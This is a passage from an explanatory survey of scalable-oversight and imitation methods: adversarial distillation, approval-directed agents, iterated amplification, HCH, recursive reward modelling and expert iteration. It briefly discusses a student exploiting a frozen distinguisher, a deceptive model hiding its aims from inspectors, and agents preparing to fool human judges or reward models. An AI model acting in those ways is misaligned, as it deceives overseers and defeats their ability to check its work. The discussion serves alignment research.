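Adversarial methods keep the demonstrations fixed and train the student to pass for their author. An early version for language models is SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The previous version of the model writes a response y′ to each prompt x in a dataset that already contains a reference response y. The new version serves as the distinguisher and learns a score f that is higher for the reference. It minimises the average of

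log(1 + exp(f(x, y′) − f(x, y)))

Training then shifts the model towards higher-scoring responses while keeping it close to its previous version, and the updated model becomes the opponent in the next round.

SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on a group of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on a separate test of conversation from 5.94 to 6.78. The model had already been through ordinary fine-tuning, and more of it on the original dataset brought no further gain and sometimes lowered the scores. Chen and colleagues prove that the training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the reference responses. The theorem assumes that the model can match that distribution, so it does not cover a student that can't.

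Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use a separate distinguisher and a much stronger teacher, GPT-5-Chat, of which they see only the text. The distinguisher D gives each response a score, and the student G and the distinguisher push the following quantity in opposite directions:

average of −log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response))

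where σ turns the difference into a probability. The distinguisher makes it small by scoring the teacher higher. The student makes it large by earning high scores, using reinforcement learning.

The baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. A student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after adversarial training. The gains were small, but adversarial training beat fine-tuning for all five students on all four test sets, and human raters usually preferred its responses too. The teacher scored 51.7, but that is not enough to conclude that the student overtook it, because another language model awarded the scores and the team chose which saved version of the student to report partly based on those scores.

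The same paper includes a small simulation relevant to the star problem. A teacher picks numbers from 0 to 9 in a pattern with several peaks, and the student can only form a single peak. Ordinary imitation spreads the student's choices across all the teacher's peaks, while adversarial training makes the student settle on one it can reach. This works well if every peak is a good way to do the task, but in the block-stacking example the only peak the robot can reach is the collapsed pile. The teacher therefore still has to offer a successful approach that the student can copy.

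Other results fit Christiano's expectations about the student and the distinguisher. When Chi and colleagues froze the distinguisher, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the distinguisher kept learning. The two also needed to start at a similar level. Without preliminary training for the distinguisher, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0, compared with 49.2 for ordinary fine-tuning and 50.8 for the full method. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) reports that even when the two are balanced, it is hard to turn the distinguisher's scores into a useful training signal.

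*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) has the distinguisher compare answers side by side. One language model plays both the student and the distinguisher, which is called the critic. The student reasons about a question and answers it. The critic sees that answer next to an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice, the student gets 1 when the critic picks the wrong answer, and each gets a set fraction of that for a tie.

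| Task and model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best rival without a checker | Adversarial training | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers, 1.5B | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 7B (wins against the expert's poem) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

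The adversarial method beat every rival that lacked a reliable checker, though the poetry result depends on GPT-5's judgements. On the number puzzle, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way came within 3.3 points of the same model trained with a checker, but in mathematics it was 9.6 points behind. It is easy to check whether a sum makes 24, but checking a mathematical answer often means solving the problem. We would expect this difference if the adversarial game needs a distinguisher that can recognise success.

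*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* advises training the distinguisher against all past strategies. The team also tested this advice by removing the store of old answers that the critic, their distinguisher, normally trains on. Accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the level of ordinary fine-tuning.

The critic receives only the student's answer, not its reasoning. On the number puzzle, the student learned to try combinations and backtrack when a total was too high, which the model trained by ordinary fine-tuning did not do. Hiding the method from the critic is a simple way around the problem that meeting halfway tries to solve, because nobody has to find a method that the learner can copy, but it also leaves the student's method without oversight.

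### People who change how they demonstrate

*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) has the human teacher adapt to the robot. The robot first learns a task from one operator, and then new people add demonstrations. If they work differently, for example by reaching down and then across where the operator reached across and then down, the robot may perform worse than before. The system therefore compares each of their movements with what the robot would have done, and an indicator turns red when the difference is large in a situation familiar to the robot. If more than 5% of a demonstration is incompatible, the system rejects it and shows the person the worst parts beside a similar demonstration by the first operator.

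The robot's success rates before and after the new demonstrations were:

| Task | Before | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut on a peg (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Fried egg onto a plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

The size of these gains is uncertain. Only four people did the hammer task and four did the egg task, and they always worked without feedback first, so practice may have helped. In the nut task, 16 people were divided at random, and the gain was the smallest. Still, filtering out the incompatible movements afterwards raised success only to 9.7% on the nut task and 22.0% on the hammer task, so it apparently mattered that people changed what they did. But they were adapting to the first operator's habits, and the same feedback would also discourage someone with a better method.

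In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) asked people to adapt to what a robot can physically do. Each participant moved a hand-held gripper. One model inferred the commands a robot would need in order to follow the motion, and another predicted where those commands would take the robot. The closer the prediction was to the person's motion, the higher the feasibility score, up to 1. Participants saw the scores on a screen after each attempt, felt the handle vibrate when the score was very low, or received both signals.

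On a task of moving a peg past an obstacle and inserting it, robots trained on demonstrations given with both signals succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 78% for the screen alone, 66% for vibration alone and 0% for the baseline. This is the closest match to Hugh's part in the game, but the comparison favours the feedback. The baseline also lacked a training rule that ignores infeasible motions, and all 15 participants gave their demonstrations without feedback first. Success required staying inside a marked workspace, which people without feedback often left, so part of the benefit may have come from learning where its edges were. An earlier study from the project, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025), found that people's motions were hard for the robot at first and became easier as they responded to the screen.

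In the circle-tracing task, where the difficulty was staying below the robot's speed limit, participants who had only the vibration to help them adapt reported more effort and frustration. Their problem was still easy compared with Hugh's, because they knew how to trace a circle and the vibration indicated when a motion was infeasible. Someone writing a proof might have to abandon their whole approach and look for one the learner could copy, without knowing whether it exists. An experiment on that search would need a hard task with several very different solutions. Researchers could rule out the solution people prefer and record how often they find another, how long it takes, and how much worse the result is.

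## Bootstrapping by copying a person who has AI help

A learner that only copies a person has no obvious way to surpass them, however well that person adapts to the learner. In bootstrapping, the learner instead copies the person working with the current version of the learner as an assistant. If the two together can do more than the person alone, a good copy of the pair can too, and that copy becomes the person's next assistant.

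### Rating Arthur with Arthur's help

Christiano described the idea in December 2014 as a way to give approval-directed agents a cleverer overseer. A person who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly cleverer than they are. That agent can help oversee a slightly cleverer one, and so on until the technology, rather than the overseer, limits how clever the agents can be.

*Act based agents* makes this sound fairly undemanding. Hugh can take days to evaluate a decision that Arthur made in seconds, or leave the judging to other people he trusts. But an action doesn't happen unless people can see how it helps them. Christiano meant human involvement to last at most until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than today.

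In the 2014 construction, Arthur proposes an action, and its rating is the one Hugh would give if the system stopped and asked him. Hugh can consult Arthur before answering. Arthur's advice is also an action, so it is rated the same way, and Hugh can consult Arthur about that rating too. The definition repeats this step forever, so nobody could carry it out in full.

Arthur can still learn from it, because the system needs only samples. As with the occasional consultations in the meeting-halfway game, it really asks Hugh only with some small probability p and otherwise relies on a model of his answers. The same rule applies to the advice that Arthur gives Hugh. If Hugh asks Arthur k questions before each rating, one real rating leads to kp others on average, and the expected number of real ratings per action is

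p + kp² + k²p³ + … = p / (1 − kp)

as long as kp is less than 1. With five questions per rating and a 1% chance of asking, Hugh gives about 105 ratings for every 10,000 actions. One model can serve every level of the regress because Hugh faces the same kind of question at each. A training example records only what he said about an action after hearing Arthur's advice.

At first Arthur has little useful advice, so the early ratings come from Hugh almost unaided. As Arthur learns, his advice improves, and so do the ratings he learns from. The old ratings presumably become a problem at some point, since Hugh was less well informed when he gave them. Relying on Arthur to help judge his own actions is also somewhat circular. Hugh can rate the advice as well as the action, but if he can't recognise a misleading explanation even with help, getting more advice about that advice won't fix the problem.

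*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) defends approval-direction but rejects this way of achieving it. (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, another name for iterated amplification.) A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Hugh couldn't rate that many, so a learned stand-in for him would have to do nearly all the rating. That stand-in is limited by what Hugh knows. If Arthur is inventing a futuristic technology and considers a plan built on a concept Hugh has never heard of, the stand-in has no basis for rating it.

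Hugh can ask Arthur to explain the concept. Arthur presumably built it from simpler ones, so a chain of explanations may lead back to something Hugh understands. But the chain may be longer than Hugh can follow in the time he has, and the 2014 construction doesn't rule that out.

The same essay uses an analogy to explain an advantage of approval-direction. Someone who admires Hugh and takes pride in being honest will not usually plan to trick Hugh into thinking them honest. The trick might win Hugh's approval later, but while planning it they imagine Hugh being appalled. Arthur should likewise judge a plan by what Hugh thinks of it beforehand, not by how pleased Hugh will be once it has worked.

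### The assisted demonstrator

Bootstrapping also works with demonstrations, at least on paper. Take the robot from *Against mimicry*, where an AI system handles the basic motions and a person combines them, and suppose the task is to put up a shelf:

1. One system learns to reach for a point, grip an object and turn it.
2. A person tells it which motion to make next, and together they put up the shelf.
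3. A second system learns from the record of their joint work to choose the motions itself.
4. The person can now ask for a whole shelf in one instruction, and combine such instructions to furnish a room.

In step 3, the person supplies the plan and the machine supplies the movement, so the second system learns something neither could have demonstrated alone. According to *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, many safety researchers had ignored imitation because it seemed limited to human-level performance. Christiano thought imitating assisted experts could take performance far beyond that level, perhaps far enough to use whatever abilities an AI system has, though he called this a big open question.

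A chess player might want one assistant to evaluate moves and another to point out the key considerations in a position. To train these assistants by imitation, the player has to demonstrate their jobs as well as the choice of moves. Training can continue without stopping between rounds, because the player can use the latest version of each assistant.

Sometimes the person adds nothing to what an algorithm already does. For example, a chess program can learn to evaluate a move from its own evaluations of the positions that follow. A person who demonstrates this rule is doing by hand what Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, does automatically. Christiano recognised this problem. A convincing demonstration of bootstrapping would need a person who adds enough beyond the mechanical rule to justify their time. He also suggested leaving aside driving and other real-time tasks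 at first, because the expert has no time to consult anyone.

Christiano was less sure about combining bootstrapping with meeting halfway. *Mimicry and meeting halfway* calls the combination subtler than the approval version but doesn't quite explain why. One likely reason is that in the approval version, better advice makes Hugh a better judge, whereas here it may lead him to give better demonstrations that Arthur can't copy. Hugh would have to use his assistants both to do the task well and to make sure Arthur could still copy him.

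### One round of the loop

Christiano later separated the process into two steps. If H is the person and A(n) is the learner after n rounds, then

A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n)))

Amplify(H, A(n)) is a slow team made up of the person, as many copies of A(n) as they want to consult, and aids such as notes or a computer. Distill trains a fast model to reproduce what the team does. In one version, A(n) takes a second to answer and the team has a day, enough for 86,400 consultations even if they happen one at a time. The team only has to be better than A(n), however inefficient it is, because distillation is supposed to restore the speed.

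The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. A search procedure used a neural network to assess many possible continuations and found better moves than the network produced on its own. The network then learned to predict the moves the search chose, which made the next search stronger. A fixed algorithm directed that search, whereas here a person decides what to ask the AI.

Christiano illustrates amplification with a person who has 20 seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A(0) can't answer this directly, so the person asks it how solubility is measured and learns that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre of water, and A(0) gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person divides the second figure by the first to get about 5.6, and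 answers that sugar is roughly six times more soluble.

The original question and this answer form a training example. After enough of these examples, A(1) should be able to make such comparisons directly, including ones the team never worked out. In the next round, someone who is asked how to separate salt from sugar can get the comparison with one question instead of three and spend the remaining time on the harder part.

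A(0) could already give the figures for salt and sugar. The improvement came from the person, who knew which questions to ask and how to use the answers. If A(0) had given a wrong figure and the person had not noticed, A(1) would have learned the mistake.

The loop doesn't need a capable learner at the start. A(0) can be a program that never replies, in which case the first round trains the learner to copy an unaided person, and amplification begins to help in the second. Some accounts instead begin with an A(0) that imitates a human assistant almost perfectly.

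The loop would produce a safe and capable system only if both steps preserved whatever made the previous system trustworthy, and if at least some people could keep finding ways to use better assistants. The finished model should take about as much compute to run as any other of its size, but nobody knew in advance how much compute its training would take.

### A very large committee

It is easier to see what the loop is copying if A(0) gives no help and distillation is perfect. Suppose each person asks five subquestions. A(1) then does what one person would do alone. A(2) does what a person would do with five such helpers, which takes six sittings in all, and A(3) stands in for 31. After n rounds, the number of sittings is

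1 + 5 + 5² + … + 5ⁿ⁻¹ = (5ⁿ − 1) / 4

Christiano calls the idealised version HCH, short for "Humans consulting HCH". HCH answers a question as a person would if they could ask HCH any subquestion. The definition is recursive, so the full tree of consultations is infinitely deep.

If we stop the tree 10 levels below the top, it contains 12,207,031 sittings, or about 6,100 years of work at an hour per sitting and 2,000 working hours a year. The loop would reach this size in 11 rounds without people having to do most of the sittings. In each round, people would provide examples by consulting the current model, which stands in for everyone further down. About 80% of the sittings are at the lowest level, where people have no help, so a good answer at the top depends on somebody splitting the work into pieces that an unaided person can do.

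Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, stresses that imitation reaches HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. To save human effort, he also suggests letting the model take the person's place on some training questions, particularly those where it is confident.

His case for HCH's safety is that it consists entirely of people, and we can choose those people and instruct them. This is encouraging, but human society also consists of people and often does things that no sensible person would have decided on. It is also trivial to make HCH safe by telling everybody to answer only arithmetic questions. The argument therefore has to be about a committee good enough to be useful. Hubinger makes HCH's usefulness depend on whether people can always divide a difficult task into easier ones. If some tasks need a flash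 of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, then a perfect copy of the tree won't manage them either. (The people in question would be trained for this work, so the failures of an untrained person prove little.)

### Copying the answer or seeking approval

The loop leaves open what the team provides and how the learner trains on it. Three versions make different choices:

| Version | What the assisted person provides | What the learner trains to do |
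|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | An answer | Give the same answer |
| Approval-based amplification | A rating of the learner's answer | Give the answer with the highest expected rating |
| Recursive reward modelling | Judgements of the learner's attempts at a task | Earn the most reward from a model of those judgements |

The main attraction of imitative amplification is that we know what perfect training would produce, namely HCH. It is also an ordinary language-modelling problem, so progress on language models should carry over. Hubinger expected it to be competitive for work such as general decision-making but not for tasks that need fine motor control.

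This approach faces the same difficulty that led to meeting halfway. A team with many assistants may do work that the model is too small to reproduce, and as the block-stacking robot showed, the closest available imitation can be useless. This problem was reportedly one of Christiano's reasons for moving towards approval. The overseer could instead give simpler examples, as if teaching a child, and make them harder until the learner stops improving, then try another approach. The coaches and rewriting methods in the previous section do roughly this, although their teachers were not teams that grew more capable with every round.

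Training also doesn't guarantee perfect imitation. A model might match the team on every training question while internally aiming at something else, and then behave differently when it matters. Hubinger would therefore have the person and the previous model inspect the new model each time the target changes. These inspectors would be at least as capable as anything the new model had learned to copy. But he thinks the model must become more capable than its targets for the method to be practical, and in any case a deceptive model might be able to hide its aims more easily than the inspectors could find them.

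Approval-based amplification lets the learner do better than anyone could demonstrate. If people are better at recognising good ideas than at having them, the learner may find arguments that nobody in HCH would have thought of. In Christiano's 2016 ALBA proposal, which follows this pattern, an agent is amplified and then supplies the feedback that trains its successor.

However, perfect training no longer leads to a tree of people. The top model is trained to win the approval of a person who consults an earlier model, which was trained to win the approval of a person who consulted a still earlier one, and so on. Training rewards each of these models for sounding convincing. Hubinger points out that a bad idea may do little damage if it fails quickly, but if its flaws take years to appear, the method will look better than it is until then. The learner might also hide facts from the person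 rating it, or make its internal workings harder to inspect.

One could ask people to rate an answer by how close it is to the one they would have given before seeing it. In theory, this leads back to HCH, but by the time people rate the answer, seeing it may have changed their idea of what they would have said.

Imitation can have these problems too. Suppose somebody in HCH solves a problem by searching through thousands of possible texts and keeping the one they like best. A faithful copy will produce the same text, even if the person liked it because it misled them. Imitative amplification is safer where people can solve a problem by dividing it up without such a search, so it makes sense to use approval only where imitation doesn't work.

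Another objection to ALBA is that whether an agent is aligned depends on what it is able to do. A reward may track human happiness well in ordinary circumstances but fail in circumstances that only a more powerful successor could bring about. If so, amplifying an aligned agent is not guaranteed to produce another aligned agent, even when every step looks like a small improvement.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) addresses the problem that most real work, such as software engineering or running a business, has no built-in score like those in Atari games. It therefore proposes training agents with a model of people's judgements, as in the backflip experiment. The method is recursive because people judge difficult work with help from agents trained in the same way on narrower tasks. To judge a large program, for instance, somebody might have one agent look for security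 holes and another explain what each part does. AI-written critiques, which later experiments tested, are a simple form of such help.

These helpers may be specialists, whereas Christiano's loop usually involves copies of one general model. The difference is not very sharp, and in 2018 one of the developers of recursive reward modelling was not entirely sure how it differed from Christiano's proposal. How far ahead the agent plans matters more. An agent that seeks reward over a whole task, unlike an approval-directed agent, can make a move that looks poor now but pays off later, as AlphaGo's move 37 did. It can also spend several steps preparing to fool the people judging it, or the model that predicts their judgements, at the end of the task. Better helpers reduce that danger only if they notice these preparations.

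### How much each overseer sees

The researcher William Saunders distinguished high-bandwidth oversight, in which each person in these schemes sees a whole task with its context, from low-bandwidth oversight, in which each person sees only a small piece.

The pieces are kept small for security, because some inputs might corrupt whoever reads them. Examples include a seductive but misleading philosophical argument, a blackmail threat or a pattern that exploits a quirk of the human mind. Such an input could arrive with the original question or turn up by chance, and a corrupted overseer could pass it on to others. If one turned up by chance in one sitting per million, the tree of 12.2 million sittings would contain about 12 cases. A person who sees at most 20 bits can receive only about a million different messages, few enough to test them all in advance, whereas nobody could test every possible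 page of text.

To work on a long document in this way, people need to refer to things they haven't read. Christiano described a scheme that stores the document in a shared memory and gives the team's leader only its location. The leader can ask a helper whether the data there looks any different from random data. The helper can ask others about smaller parts, and their messages can point to further locations or other helpers, so a very short message can refer to an enormous amount of material. The leader can also run a program on the memory and see only its result.

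But people then lose most of what makes them useful. A bilingual reader can tell at a glance that a translated poem sounds wrong, but someone who sees two words at a time would need an explicit procedure for this, and few people could write one. The overseers could get round this by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understands. But the result would then depend on the program, so it would no longer be very reassuring that everybody in the tree is sensible. Telling them not to run such programs would fix this, but it is hard to see how they would then translate the poem.

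## Iterated amplification as a training algorithm

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) at OpenAI turned the loop into a working training algorithm in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and tried it on five puzzles. The experiment tests whether a learner can improve by copying a target it helps to produce. It can't show whether people can split up hard questions, because a short hand-written program took the person's place.

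### Four processes at once

The paper calls the overseer H and the learner X. To answer a question Q, H poses a subquestion and X answers it. H then uses that answer to choose the next subquestion. After a fixed number k of these steps, H gives a final answer A.

Christiano's earlier description had separate rounds, each ending with a finished learner. Here, four processes run in parallel throughout training:

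1. H answers randomly drawn questions with X's help, and the system stores each session as a transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. A second model, H′, trains on these transcripts to predict what H does, meaning which subquestion H asks next and what final answer H gives.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system keeps each question and its final answer.
4. X trains on those pairs, by ordinary supervised learning, to give the final answer straight away.

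X trains only on examples that H′ and X produce together, never on H's own sessions. H can therefore stop after a few thousand sessions, while X continues training on millions of examples.

H′ needs so little data because it only has to learn what to ask and how to combine the replies, not how to answer a hard question itself. In these puzzles, that is usually a rule of a line or two. X's answers are random at first and mostly right by the end, so H keeps receiving new kinds of replies, and H′ must keep learning what H does with each. When the replies are inconsistent or inconclusive, H returns a question mark instead of an answer.

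Each question is about a body of facts, such as a complete map of a network. X reads all the facts, but H and H′ see only questions and answers. If H needs a fact, it asks a "primitive question", such as whether two points are neighbours, and the system immediately gives the correct answer. H therefore coordinates work on material it never sees as a whole, much like the overseers in the low-bandwidth schemes. This arrangement also made training about ten times faster, because X processes the facts once and then answers many questions about them.

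### The thirteenth power, by hand

One of the puzzles uses a permutation σ, which sends each number from 1 to N to a number in the same range, with no two going to the same place. The question is where a number x ends up after k applications of σ, written σᵏ(x), for any k from 2 to 63. H knows two rules and can look up a single application of σ:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Take a permutation of eight numbers in which 1 goes to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5 and 5 back to 1, while 3, 8 and 6 form a separate cycle. Suppose the question is σ¹³(1). Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H does the following:

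1. It asks X for σ⁶(1), and X replies 4.
2. It asks X for σ⁶(4), and X replies 2.
3. It looks up σ(2) and answers 7.

The pair "σ¹³(1), 7" becomes a training example for X. The system doesn't break the problem down any further, so this works only if X can already compute sixth powers. X learned to do this from examples in which H asked for third powers. For σ⁶(1), H asks for σ³(1), which is 7, and then σ³(7), which is 4. H can find third powers without X, using three lookups. Starting from 1, these give 4, 2 and 7.

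The full decomposition of the question about the 13th power contains two questions about sixth powers, four about third powers and 13 lookups. Applying σ thirteen times also takes 13 lookups, so the decomposition saves no work by itself. Christiano and colleagues point out that none of their five decompositions would be efficient if a computer ran it as a recursive program. The saving comes from X, which learns to answer the questions at each level directly and may use a method quite unlike H's.

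### Five puzzles and a moving target

The table describes the puzzles and gives the number of calls to H that each one needed over the whole of training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is x after k applications of σ? | Ask for half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Look up the definition, ask for y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
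| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group containing x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along one-way links? | Ask for the first stop, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0∗∗1∗∗? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first ∗, and add the two answers | 10,000 |

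In the shortest-path program, H finds the first stop on the way from x to y by asking X for one and then getting a second suggestion, which is either another answer from X or a random neighbour of x. If both suggestions are real neighbours of x, H asks X how far each is from y and keeps the nearer one. H improves on X by comparing guesses rather than breaking the question down, and the comparisons become more reliable as X's estimates of distance improve. A real overseer might often work like this, since people who can't break a problem into smaller ones can sometimes still pick the better of two suggestions.

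All five puzzles have a size N, whose maximum grows from 8 to 64 during training. The maximum goes up a step whenever X matches at least 85% of the answers in its training data. This measures X's agreement with H′ and its helpers rather than its accuracy, so the curriculum doesn't need an answer key. Question marks don't count towards the 85%, because X could predict them easily without having learned the task. Half the examples have the current maximum size, and the rest are mostly smaller. Ordinary supervised learning also needed a curriculum to learn these puzzles in a reasonable time, even with the correct answers.

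Because X helps generate its own training data, one bad update could spoil the next batch of examples, which X would then learn from. The team therefore had H′ consult a version of X whose weights were averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training batches, instead of the latest version. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow learning.

### Results against an answer key

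Christiano and colleagues compared their method with supervised learning from the correct answers. They didn't expect amplification to do better, since it is meant for tasks where nobody has those answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles and was at worst modestly slower than supervised learning.

Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question. The system runs X and H′ 3 to 10 times each to produce one training pair, and X then trains on that pair about 10 times, so producing a pair takes roughly as much computation as training on it. The team produced the pairs on a second machine in parallel, which kept the total time about the same.

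The two methods differed most in how much outside input they needed, which is the part a person would have to supply. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Even ten million answers would be more than 400 times the highest number of calls. Amplification reduced only this input, since X needed slightly more training steps than it did under supervised learning.

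It is uncertain how well this carries over to real tasks. The paper predicts that they will need many more examples of decomposition, and that modelling H might require a high-quality language model. Such models now exist, and they have been trained on a lot of text about how people approach problems. The paper also argues that decomposing a task with X's help is strictly easier than doing the task without X. This is true in the sense that anyone who can do the task alone can ignore X, but it may be only slightly easier. Someone who can't prove a theorem may also not know which intermediate result to ask for.

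For permutation powering, the team plotted accuracy separately for powers 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63, which need successively deeper recursion. The amplified system soon gets squares and cubes right, because H can compute them alone. X learns these from the amplified system, which can then use X's answers to compute the next group, and so on up to the highest powers. At every depth, X is less accurate than the amplified system it imitates. The amplified system is slightly less accurate at each depth than X is one level below, because it needs several correct answers from X. If X gets 95% of sixth powers right and its errors are independent, the amplified system will get about 90% of 13th powers right. More training at the lower levels can reduce this loss, but that doesn't settle whether errors would shrink or grow over many rounds of a less tidy task.

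The experiment also left out most of what could go wrong with a human overseer. H's rules were correct, so a perfect copy of the full tree would have given correct answers. H also received a true reply to every primitive question, whereas someone advising on economic policy may start from bad statistics. And the puzzles had known answers, so the team could see whether X was improving, which would be harder to check on the tasks the method is meant for.

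The experiment also simplified the choice of questions X is trained on, which have to include every subquestion H might ask, or X will be a poor helper. If the team had chosen the power k evenly between 2 and 63, squares and cubes would have made up only about 3% of the questions, although everything else depends on them. The team instead gave each of the five groups of powers the same share, so squares and cubes made up 20%. This was easy because the team knew H's rules in advance. In the paper's example of a realistic task, comparing two designs for a public transport system, the subquestions range from interest rates to the needs of particular groups of passengers. Whoever trained X would have to anticipate these subquestions or collect them during training.

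### What the winner of a game adds

The algorithm closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) applied the method to the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. In their terms, the "expert" is a search that simulates thousands of continuations of the game, and the "apprentice" is a network that copies the search and guides it.

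After training on 400,000 positions, the apprentice alone was about as strong as the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. With the apprentice guiding it, the search beat the original version in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave a win rate of only 56%. Over further rounds, later apprentices playing without any search comfortably beat earlier experts that had searched through thousands of continuations.

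According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that advantage the next apprentice picks up. Iterated amplification depends on the same two quantities. Progress stops if the assisted person is no better than the learner, or if the learner can't absorb the improvement.

The apprentice's strength also depends on whether it learns the move the search chose or the share of simulations the search gave to each move. Both kinds of network predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one that learned the shares was about 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The shares are similar when two moves are almost equally good, so training penalizes the network only mildly for confusing them and puts more emphasis on decisions where the choice of move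 matters more. In the 2018 experiments, X learned only the amplified system's final answer.

The AlphaGo Zero team developed the method independently, and Anthony and colleagues estimate that its training used about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the quantity that training minimises as

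(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

plus a penalty on large weights. For each move a, πₐ is the probability that the search gives it and pₐ the probability that the network gives it. The outcome z is +1 if the current player went on to win and −1 if not, and v is the network's prediction of z. The sum is an imitation loss like the one for behavioural cloning, with the search as demonstrator. The squared term has no counterpart in iterated amplification. It compares the network's prediction with the actual result, which the rules of Go determine, and the search then uses those predictions to choose better moves.

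Learning from the outcomes of games took AlphaGo Zero beyond what it could have learned from people. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human experts' games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting from random play. Each new version of AlphaGo Zero's network could also be tested in games against the current one and kept only if it won. Two advisers on public transport can't be compared this way, because the long-term results of their advice take years to arrive and people disagree about how to weigh cheap fares against short waits.

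In iterated amplification, the only standard is how H divides a question and combines the replies. If H combines them badly, nothing in the loop corrects the error. The 2018 paper shows that training can still be stable and efficient without an outside score, at least when H's rules are sound.

Even in Go, where the winner of each game is clear, the distilled network never played as well as the network amplified by search. After 40 days and 29 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone had only 3,055, below the 3,739 of the earlier program that beat Lee Sedol. Using the fast network without the slow search would therefore have meant losing most of the superhuman ability.

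### The model's own reasoning as the amplifier

Language models can also spend more computation on a question by writing a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how this could be used in the same loop. In the amplification step, a fast model M₀ reasons at length. In the distillation step, M₁ is trained to give the same final answers without the long reasoning. M₁ can then reason at length to produce the answers used to train M₂.

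Ord thought it was "not at all clear" that this would work. It might level off quickly, need ever larger models, take too long per round or require years of engineering. It might also succeed only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. The number of rounds could be a problem too. By Ord's account, AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games per round, so 29 million games come to about 1,160 rounds. (Ord gives 1,960, but that figure uses the number of games from a shorter run and contains a slip in the division.)

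In this loop, unlike Christiano's, no person coordinates the copies of the model or decides how to combine their answers, so something else has to make the slow answer better than the fast one. For example, the model can produce several separate chains of reasoning and combine them, which *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) calls parallel thinking. It can combine them by taking a majority vote, letting an outside scorer pick the best one, or reading them all and writing a new answer.

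A majority vote needs no judge, but it helps only if the correct answer is already the most likely one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, the vote becomes almost certain to be wrong as the number of samples grows. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 101 samples is right about 98% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if the percentages are reversed. Training on the results of such votes would presumably make a model more consistent, including on some questions that it gets wrong.

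Recent methods called on-policy self-distillation use a correct solution instead. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the same model as both teacher and student, and only the teacher sees the solution, as in the method of Zhu and colleagues. But the student trains on its own attempts instead of the expert's text. Because the solution is the amplifier, the method can only be used on problems that somebody has already solved.

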